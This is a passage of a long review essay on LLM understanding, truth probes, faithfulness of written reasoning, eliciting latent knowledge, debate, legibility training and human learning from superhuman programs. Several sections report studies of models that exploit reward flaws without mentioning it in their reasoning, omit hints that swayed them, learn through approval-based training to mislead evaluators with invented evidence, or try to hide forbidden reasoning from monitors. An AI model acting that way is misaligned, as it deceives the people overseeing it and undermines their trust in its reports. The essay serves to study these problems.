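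"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but often failed to use the ones they had defined correctly. They got 40% of the tasks wrong when writing an example, 40% when editing one, and about 27.5% when deciding whether something was an example. The paper reports this last error rate as 0.55 because it doubles the rate so that 1 means guessing. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly said that it did not rhyme.

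*Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, an essay on LessWrong, replies that students also pass exams by memorising definitions and typical problems. The objection is serious because the experiment had no human comparison group. Mancoridis and colleagues only give examples of mistakes that they believe a person who understood the concept would not make. Some questions also required judgement. For the psychological biases, behavioural scientists labelled posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy might disagree with them about whether a particular post is an example of it.

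Mancoridis and colleagues also ran a test that does not depend on expert judgment. They asked each model to write an example or a non-example of a concept, and then asked it separately whether the result was an example. On average, the models contradicted themselves 11% of the time, with rates from 1.5% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built from DeepSeek-V3, contradicted itself 2% of the time, compared with 6.5% for V3. But R1 got 52% of the editing tasks wrong, while V3 got 36% wrong, so training a model to reason does not reliably make it better at using concepts.

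Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, thinks the architecture of language models causes the gap between stating a principle and carrying it out. If he were right, the gap should persist as models of the same general design improve. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) offers some evidence, although it used a different test. It presents 400 scenarios about human rights in everyday life and scores from 1 to 5 how well a model comprehends a situation and how well it reasons about what the situation permits. All 15 models scored lower on reasoning, by 24% on average. The gap was 28 to 37% for the four weakest models but only 5% for GPT-6.1-sol, which scored 4.41 for comprehension and 4.17 for reasoning. A 4 may be harder to get on one scale than on the other, so the 5% gap may not mean much by itself. The narrowing from weaker to stronger models is better evidence, and it counts against a limit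 fixed by the architecture.

A failure also does not prove that an ability is missing. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) gives the example of letter-counting errors, like the one DeepSeek-V3 made with "DEEPSEEK". Language models process text in chunks instead of single letters, so such an error is weak evidence about whether they can count. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a model may be unable to answer in the format a test requires, even though the probabilities it assigns to possible answers show that it has the relevant ability. Such explanations are useful as long as people test them. Otherwise, one could excuse any failure by saying that the model had the ability but something prevented it from using it. In the letter-counting case, if a model counts correctly once it has spelled out the word, the chunks probably caused the error.

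### Facts and truth inside the network

A probe is a small program that researchers train to read a property from a network's internal activity. For example, they can record a model's activity while it processes thousands of true and false statements, train a probe to tell the true ones from the false, and test it on new statements. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) reported accuracies of 71 to 83% with this method in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*.

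Before studying how reasoning helps models recall facts, Gekhman and colleagues used probes to look for facts that models encode but do not state. In *Inside-Out* (2025), they took a set of answers to each question and paired every correct answer with every incorrect one. They measured a model's knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer ranked higher. For example, two correct wordings and three wrong answers make six pairs, and ranking five of them correctly gives a score of 0.83.

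Researchers ranked each model's answers once by the probabilities the model gave them and once by a probe's scores. Across three small open models, the probe's ranking was better by 40% in relative terms, as when a score rises from 0.50 to 0.70. In some cases, the probe ranked a correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The probe was trained on other questions with known answers, so it could not have memorized the answers to the new ones. The result shows that the information was present in the network, but not that the model could use it.

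Probes can also stop working when the wording changes. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two kinds of truth probe on negated statements and found that they often failed. For example, a probe that had learned to associate "Paris" with "France" could label both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typos to statements and rephrased them without changing their meaning. The less the statements resembled the models' training text, the worse the probes separated true from false.

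In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) argue that at least the failures on negation can be fixed. They found two directions in a network's internal activity. One separates true from false in both affirmative and negated statements. The other also separates them, but reverses when a statement is negated. Earlier probes had mixed the two. A probe that kept them apart reached 94% accuracy, though mostly on simple statements.

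Better accuracy does not remove Levinstein and Herrmann's conceptual objection that a probe may track something that merely coincides with truth in the test data. They directed it partly at a method that Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Without using labels, the method looks for a property that a model's internal activity assigns to exactly one of each pair of opposite statements, since exactly one of them must be true. But other properties also meet this condition, such as being what most people believe or what an encyclopaedia would state. Each of these applies to exactly one of the statements "The Earth is flat" and "The Earth is not flat".

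Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the problem in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*. They added the opinion of a character called Alice to texts that a model had to classify, and the method often learned to detect Alice's opinion instead of the correct answer. Researchers can rule out such alternatives by including cases where Alice is wrong, but only if they know the correct answers. Distinguishing "true" from "what experts currently believe" is much harder, because nobody can compile a labelled set of truths that no expert knows.

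Experiments that alter a network's activity are more informative than probes alone. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) shifted a model's internal activity along a direction they had identified with truth, and the model then treated false statements as true. This is good evidence that the model was using whatever the direction represents, though that might be something close to truth rather than truth itself. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) note that most of these methods start from a category people already have, such as truth, and would miss any distinctions that a model uses but people have no concept for. They argue that such distinctions are possible but leave open whether real models have them.

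### Whether written reasoning reports what determined the answer

Probes are useful even for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, because a model's account of its reasoning can be wrong. Similarly, Carla could divide to find her answer and then say that she guessed it. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reports what actually determined the answer.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it that did not mention the pattern. Such biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points.

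Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had normally influenced it, so faithful reasoning should mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

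They also used reinforcement learning in environments with a deliberate flaw that let a model earn rewards for wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of the problems, but in five of the six environments its reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. These models date from early 2025, so the percentages may be quite different for current ones. The experiment still shows that training on results alone can teach a model a shortcut that its written reasoning rarely mentions.

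People misreport their reasons too. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the rightmost pair most often. They said they had chosen for quality, and nearly all of them denied that position had mattered. Something similar can happen when a model does simple arithmetic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had got 95, the model described adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, the method taught in school.

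Adding two small numbers or following a hint takes so little computation that a model can do it without writing anything down, but a long calculation requires written steps. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a forbidden task was hard enough to require written reasoning, models had great difficulty hiding it from a system that read their reasoning, unless the researchers gave them substantial help. Written steps therefore reveal more about how models solve hard problems than the experiments with hints suggest. The faithfulness of those steps matters most when the reader cannot check all of them.

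In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models tune software and explain why their changes should work, which is different from explaining their own reasoning. In one task, the models chose settings for a compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions. They could see little of what their changes did, and their actions succeeded more often than their explanations were correct, by 31 percentage points. In the other task, they tuned the training of a machine-learning model and could observe more of the effects. There, correct explanations were more common than successful actions, by 30 points. With only two tasks, something other than how much the models could observe could have caused the difference. The explanations were coherent in both tasks, so readers could not have used coherence to tell which ones were correct.

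### Eliciting latent knowledge

Training a model to report what it represents as true might avoid these difficulties. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, explained why this is hard in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault while the owners watch through a camera. The system contains a network that predicts what the camera will show. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The network might have to represent the theft to predict what the camera shows, but the owners would see nothing wrong.

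The owners therefore want to train a "reporter", an additional part of the system that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They reward it for correct answers in cases where they know what happened. Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe two reporters that this training might produce. A direct translator reports what the network represents. A human simulator predicts what the owners would believe after watching the camera and gives that as its answer. Both reporters give the same answer and earn the same reward whenever the owners judge the situation correctly. They differ only when the owners are mistaken, and the owners would then reward the wrong answer.

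More training examples of the same kind cannot solve this problem. Training might even favour the human simulator, since the simulator also matches the labels that the owners got wrong. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered many ways to favour the direct translator, such as penalising reporters that are too complicated or too slow, and looked for circumstances in which each would fail. They wanted a method that works in the worst case, which is a very demanding standard. Real networks might happen to learn direct translation, but the owners would need evidence of this before relying on it.

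In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created a measurable version of the problem by training models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained probes on prompts without Bob and tested whether the probes could recover the correct answer when the model gave the wrong one. True and false answers were harder to tell apart when the prompt included Bob, and the best method recovered 89% of that difference. It still recovered 75% when the test questions were harder than the ones used to train the probe.

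This is encouraging, because someone in the owners' position would also have to train a probe on easy questions and apply it to hard ones. But the researchers had given the models a simple reason to answer wrongly, and they knew the correct answers to the hard questions. A model that solves problems beyond its trainers' abilities may represent its answers to those problems differently from its answers to easier ones. If so, the probe could fail, and the trainers would have no answer key with which to detect the failure.

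## Experiments and surveys on how people judge answers they cannot check

Most users of a language model can't train probes on it, so they have to decide whether to accept an answer by looking at the answer itself and, often, an explanation. To test how well people do this, researchers choose questions whose answers they know and make sure that participants can't easily work them out, for example by limiting their time or withholding a relevant text. The experiments have to count how many wrong answers people accept as well as how many right ones, because someone who accepts everything will accept all the right answers.

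### Training on human approval

In posttraining, developers often reward a model for answers that a second model, trained on people's ratings, predicts people will approve of. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes answers better or only more convincing.

In one task, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, chose between two answers to a question about a long passage. They could see the passage and a model's argument for one of the answers, but had only three minutes. In the other task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The researchers compared how the groups judged a model's output before and after the training.

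| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, people's judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Passages, preferences of users of a public chatbot site | 9.4 | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Programs, the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

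Training barely increased how often the answers were correct, but evaluators accepted many more of the wrong ones. With the first reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time about questions with two possible answers, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Before training, the model's arguments sometimes supported one answer at the start and the other at the end, which revealed its errors. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more believable. Its programs also became harder to read, so the students had to rely on their own tests, which were usually simple. In one example, a wrong program from the trained model passed every test a student wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones, so carelessness does not explain their extra errors.

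For programs, Wen and colleagues based the reward on passing the two simplest tests rather than on people's judgments, because this resembled the way students checked programs. When they rewarded correctness instead, the model misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect a related problem wherever people choose between two systems' answers. In its mathematical model, a system that does not know the answer gains by giving a moderate one, because the evaluator is less likely to have information that contradicts it.

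Wen and colleagues trained models from 2023 with only about seven billion weights. A stronger model would make fewer errors, but its errors might be harder to spot, and the experiment cannot show which effect would be larger.

### Explanations for people who lack the expertise

A more recent experiment tested people who lacked the training to check the answers, not just the time. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a very hard Indian entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Five groups of 25 people saw different kinds of explanation. Because half the answers were wrong, the table's third column can be derived from the published figures.

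| What participants saw besides the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full reasoning told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw arguments on both sides, though they accepted more of both right and wrong answers. These figures do not support the paper's conclusion that only arguments on both sides helped people tell the two apart. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which the paper calls "false trust", was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw only the answer, although the paper claims that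 reasoning and one-sided arguments increased it. Each group made about 200 judgements, so a difference of six or seven points in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The clearest result is that even the best groups misjudged four answers in ten.

Research on news also shows a difference between trusting more and judging better. In *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025), participants rated articles about South Africa from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true). South Africans rated the articles 3.45 on average, compared with 3.04 for people from other countries. Their errors were smaller than the other group's on true articles but larger on fake ones.

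Some kinds of extra information may be more useful than an explanation. Kim and colleagues, cited by Palod and colleagues, found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. However, the training that Wen and colleagues studied removed many visible inconsistencies.

### Why being convinced is weak evidence

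In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people who had good reason to be persuasive. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something unrelated.

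The strongest human group was 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than the control chat did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After 43 of the debaters had practised against the AI and seen what it would have written in their place, they still moved opinions 4.1 points less than the AI did. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 by 21.3 pence.

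The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers restricted the AI to human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better (R² of 0.89) than the number of accurate claims did (0.75). Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that claims persuade people whether or not they are accurate. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only 13 groups and the two counts largely rise together.

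Being convinced of a claim is evidence for it only if one is more likely to be convinced of true claims than of false ones. Suppose that half of a system's claims are true, and that it convinces a listener of 60% of the true ones and 50% of the false ones. Then 60 of every 110 claims she accepts will be true, or 55%. If a more persuasive system convinces her of 90% of the true claims and 85% of the false ones, she will be convinced far more often, but only 51% of the claims she accepts will be true. Palod and colleagues observed something close to the first case. When people who had read a one-sided argument accepted an answer, it was correct 56% of the time, compared with 50% for all the answers they saw.

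Most of the policy proposals in the persuasion experiments were matters of judgement with no agreed right answer, so the experiments do not show that AI convinces people of falsehoods as easily as of truths. Some participants may have changed their minds because they learned something true. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. This fading does little to protect someone who has to act on an answer straight away.

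### Two systems arguing against each other

A listener may be harder to mislead if someone equally persuasive argues the other side. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two systems defend different answers and a judge chooses between them.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which could read the story, debated for three rounds, one defending the right answer and the other the wrong one. They could quote from the story, and a program confirmed which quotations were genuine. For comparison, some judges heard from a single adviser, who defended the wrong answer half the time. The judges, 21 people whom the researchers had trained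 and selected, chose correctly 88% of the time after a debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with no help.

In tests with AI judges, the researchers also varied how persuasive the systems were. More persuasive debaters led the judges to the right answer more often, but a more persuasive single adviser, with no opponent, led them to it less often. The genuine quotations probably contributed a great deal to the debaters' result. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, a debater could have invented a different story and the judge could not have noticed. The debaters' only advantage over the judges was access to the text, whereas future systems may also reason in ways that judges cannot follow.

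*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, without verified quotations. The debates concerned scientific and technological developments that participants knew little about, such as supersonic aircraft. About half the participants started with a false general belief, for example that no such aircraft had ever existed. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but barely changed after advice from a single adviser, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

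These percentages correspond to 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people. Guessing would produce 46 on average, and 53 or more about 9% of the time. The experiment is better evidence that debate corrects some mistaken beliefs than that it makes people reliable. In another group, accuracy also rose after a debate, from 52% to 63%, but the rise was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Letting several people vote after reading the debate raised accuracy from 43% to 62.5%, but letting them discuss it with one another did not raise it further.

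High confidence was also a less reliable sign of a correct judgment than in the earlier experiment. Khan and colleagues' judges were right 94% of the time when they were at least 75% confident. In the later experiment, people who were at least that confident were right only 74% of the time.

Replacing the human judge with an AI system would save expert time, but Carro and colleagues found that debate did not consistently make AI judges more accurate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites related work on debate and three other ways of supervising a stronger system. In that work, debate worked best for a given difference in ability between the supervisor and the supervised system, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

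### Making answers easier to check

Researchers can also train a system to write solutions that a weaker reader can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed why this might be necessary by training a model on school mathematics and rewarding only correct final answers. The model became accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. Human checkers, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate at judging them.

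The researchers then trained a solver together with a much smaller checker. They rewarded the solver for convincing the checker, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "deceptive" role. After each round, they trained a new checker on both kinds of solution, so that it learned to catch the errors that had fooled earlier checkers. Over the rounds, people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately, although no person had taken part in the training. By the end, people could judge these solutions as well as those of the original model, which solved far fewer problems. The deceptive solutions became harder for people to judge, but Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result comes from a pilot study with possible design flaws.

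The method reduced accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the checkable solver got about 60% of the problems right, compared with 80% for the one trained only on correctness. They avoided this loss by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. Accuracy was 57.0% before rewriting and 56.9% after it, while their version of the older method reached only 22.3%. But they used small, old models and did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. The original human tests also measured the effect of time pressure more than lack of ability, since most adults can do school mathematics if they have enough time.

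*Trust but Verify* (2026) tested stronger models on much harder questions. GPT-5.5 answered 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the answers. The procedure marked about half the answers as high-confidence, and 59% of these were correct, compared with 31% of the rest. In mathematics, the figures were 77% and 28%. In engineering, the high-confidence answers were correct less often than the others, but there were only 25 questions. A reader who accepted only the high-confidence answers would be wrong less often than one who accepted every answer, but would still be wrong 41% of the time.

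A better layout may help people check reasoning themselves. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) compared interactive presentations of a model's reasoning with ordinary text, again using school mathematics. People judged the reasoning more accurately with the interactive versions for most types of error, but the difference was not statistically significant for any individual type.

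### Stated trust and actual reliance

Outside experiments, people decide which answers to check. Relying on an unchecked answer can be reasonable when the system has a good record on similar questions, so the share of people who do it would not by itself show how many are making a mistake. That share is also hard to measure with surveys.

In interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), most participants said they could generally tell whether ChatGPT was right, especially on subjects they knew. Some looked answers up, while others relied on intuition or odd phrasing. These methods are least useful on unfamiliar subjects, where people most need help, and fluent text can contain errors without any odd phrasing.

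People also cannot report errors they never noticed. Suppose 10 of the 100 answers a user receives are wrong and she notices 4 of them. She remembers only the errors she noticed, so she may sincerely say that she can usually tell when an answer is wrong. She would have the same memories if she had missed 40 errors instead of 6. A survey of many such users would measure very precisely how well they think they can spot errors, but not how well they actually can.

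People asked whether they check answers may overstate how often they do, because checking sounds responsible. Usage records avoid this problem but are incomplete. A company can see that a user asked no further questions, but not whether she consulted a colleague or ignored the answer. To measure unjustified reliance, researchers need to know which answers were wrong and what people did with them, as in the experiment by Palod and colleagues. Participants in that experiment rated the model's reasoning and its summaries as the least helpful explanations of how it had reached its answer, yet those who saw the full reasoning accepted more answers than those who saw none.

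People's stated trust in a source and their reliance on it can move in opposite directions. The economist Filipe Campante describes an experiment that he and three colleagues ran with readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a major German newspaper. One group tried to tell real pictures from AI-generated ones, which made them more worried about AI-generated misinformation. A control group saw only real pictures and guessed where they came from. Afterwards, the first group reported less trust in news from many sources, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, but visited the newspaper's site more and were more likely to remain subscribers.

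Campante's explanation is that a source can become less reliable and more useful at the same time. Suppose a reader can identify genuine pictures 95% of the time on her own and 99% with a newspaper's help. If convincing fakes reduce these figures to 60% and 90%, she has good reason to trust the newspaper less, but its help now improves her accuracy by 30 percentage points instead of 4. A survey of trust alone would therefore have given the wrong idea of what readers were about to do.

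Campante expects AI to increase demand for human experts in a similar way, because it produces expert-looking material that non-experts cannot assess. The newspaper experiment supports this only indirectly, because its participants already read a newspaper with an established reputation, whereas someone with an unfamiliar AI answer may not know which expert to ask. Higher demand also does not show that people chose a reliable source, since a source with an undeserved reputation could benefit from the same doubts.

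## Whether people learn from machines that outperform them

If people could learn from a machine how to solve problems themselves, they would not have to judge its answers by how convincing they sound. But when a machine solves problems for people, they lose some of the practice they would have learned from. Board games provide the longest record of what happens, because programs have been stronger than the best human players at chess since the 1990s and at Go since 2016.

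### Professional Go after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, and the gap has since widened. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human Go player has exceeded an Elo rating of 3,900, while a later version of AlphaGo reached 5,185. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often each will win, and a human rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against that version.

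In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of their games. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate how much each move lowered the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. A move that lowered it by 3 percentage points scored 97. The scores barely changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. The review *Computers and chess masters* cites a study by Choi and colleagues in which move quality rose by over half a percentage point within a year of a free program's release in early 2017 and levelled off at a gain of two points. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

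Players also began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence missing from all earlier games in their records. Before the superhuman programs appeared, these novel moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, they were only about 0.09 points worse, because novel moves had improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60.

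Professionals might simply have copied the programs. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often human moves match those of such a program, and suggests copying as an explanation. If players had only memorised moves, as Ann memorised her answer key, they should have improved only where they had a move to copy. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

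- They looked at the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and these had improved too.
- Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of games had become unlike any earlier game by move 21.
- Players responded better when an opponent had just departed from the program's preferred moves, which a memorised sequence would not cover.
- Novel moves still came earlier after 2016 when the researchers added 600,000 program moves to the older records, so that moves copied from a program were less likely to count as new.

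These tests make it unlikely that professionals only memorised whole openings, but they are weaker evidence against memorisation of smaller patterns. Go players have long studied standard sequences for a single corner of the board. A player could learn a new one from a program and use it on an otherwise unfamiliar board without knowing why it works.

A comparison of play before and after 2016 cannot show that the programs caused the improvement. Better evidence comes from Korean players in the army, who had no access to the new programs. According to *Computers and chess masters*, they did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Army life may also have left them less time to practise, so this evidence is good but not conclusive.

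Go players could study AlphaGo's games in 2016, but Choi and colleagues found little improvement until players could run a program themselves, so watching a stronger player was apparently not enough. With a program at home, a player can try any move and immediately see how it changes the estimated chance of winning and which replies the program predicts. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) likewise concludes that observing an AI's reasoning process seems to improve human decisions.

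### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Go players had to work out for themselves what the programs were doing. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract ideas from a program and teach them. AlphaZero, also from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. Its network judges positions and suggests moves, and a search then explores where those moves lead. The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, much like the truth directions in experiments with probes. They proceeded in five steps:

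1. They compared two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, and kept positions in which the two preferred different moves. Ideas behind such moves were probably ones that AlphaZero had learned late in training.
2. For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and several lines that it had considered and rated lower. They then searched for a direction along which the network's activity scored higher at each step of the preferred line than at the same step of the others. For plans that work by avoiding something, they looked for lower scores instead. They favoured directions that involved few of the network's units, to leave out irrelevant information.
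3. They collected other positions in which the same direction separated the preferred line from a worse one. These became puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.
4. To find out whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of the puzzles. They trained it on some puzzles, tested it on others and compared it with a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
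5. To find out whether a concept was new, they checked whether they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that were left.

Fewer than 2% of candidates passed both filters. The novelty check is rough, because grandmasters know many ideas they rarely get to play.

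In one puzzle, the natural move is to develop a bishop to a square in front of the king. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, provoking Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square in front of the king. In the line AlphaZero calculated, White later gives up the queen, worth 9 points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop, worth 6 together. The sacrifice works only because the advanced pawn has left Black's king exposed.

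Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the test. Each first solved puzzles on three or four concepts without help, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no verbal explanations and did not know which puzzles shared a concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
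|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because whole-puzzle changes in this pattern have a standard error of at least 0.3 across the 13 concepts. The true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles.

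A more serious weakness is that no grandmasters studied random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison, although the researchers did run this comparison with the program they trained. As they acknowledge, the players may have learned only to look for strange moves. The results are therefore decent evidence that top experts can learn something from a machine's examples, but not that they learned the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues also found the concepts hard to put into words. A grandmaster might have learned to find such moves without being able to state the principle behind them, which is what mathematicians want when they work through a machine's proof.

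### When help replaced practice

Grandmasters and Go professionals were already experts when they began studying with programs. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested AI help on nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, students practised on problems, and then they took an exam on similar problems without help. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise with only their books and notes or with one of two assistants based on GPT-4. GPT Base worked like ordinary ChatGPT. GPT Tutor had the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer.

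The scores below combine the average scores of students without AI with the estimated effect of each assistant. Both sets of figures come from the paper's first version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Score in the unaided exam |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Students with GPT Base did 48% better in practice than students who had only their books, but then did 17% worse in the exam. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores, but its users did no better in the exam than the students who had only their books.

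One possible reason is that GPT Base taught students mistakes. When the researchers asked it the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. But its faulty reasoning on a practice problem did not clearly lower students' scores on the matching exam problem. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the assistant mainly as a "crutch". That is plausible, but their analysis does not prove it. For problems that GPT Base always got right, the estimated loss was 3.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

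Working programmers also learned less with AI help. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library new to all of them. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which is about 15% of the available points (the paper says 17%), and was not significantly faster at the tasks. The difference was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check code written by a machine. Programmers without AI had met more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own.

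Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of how people used the assistant and sorted them into six groups:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
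| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
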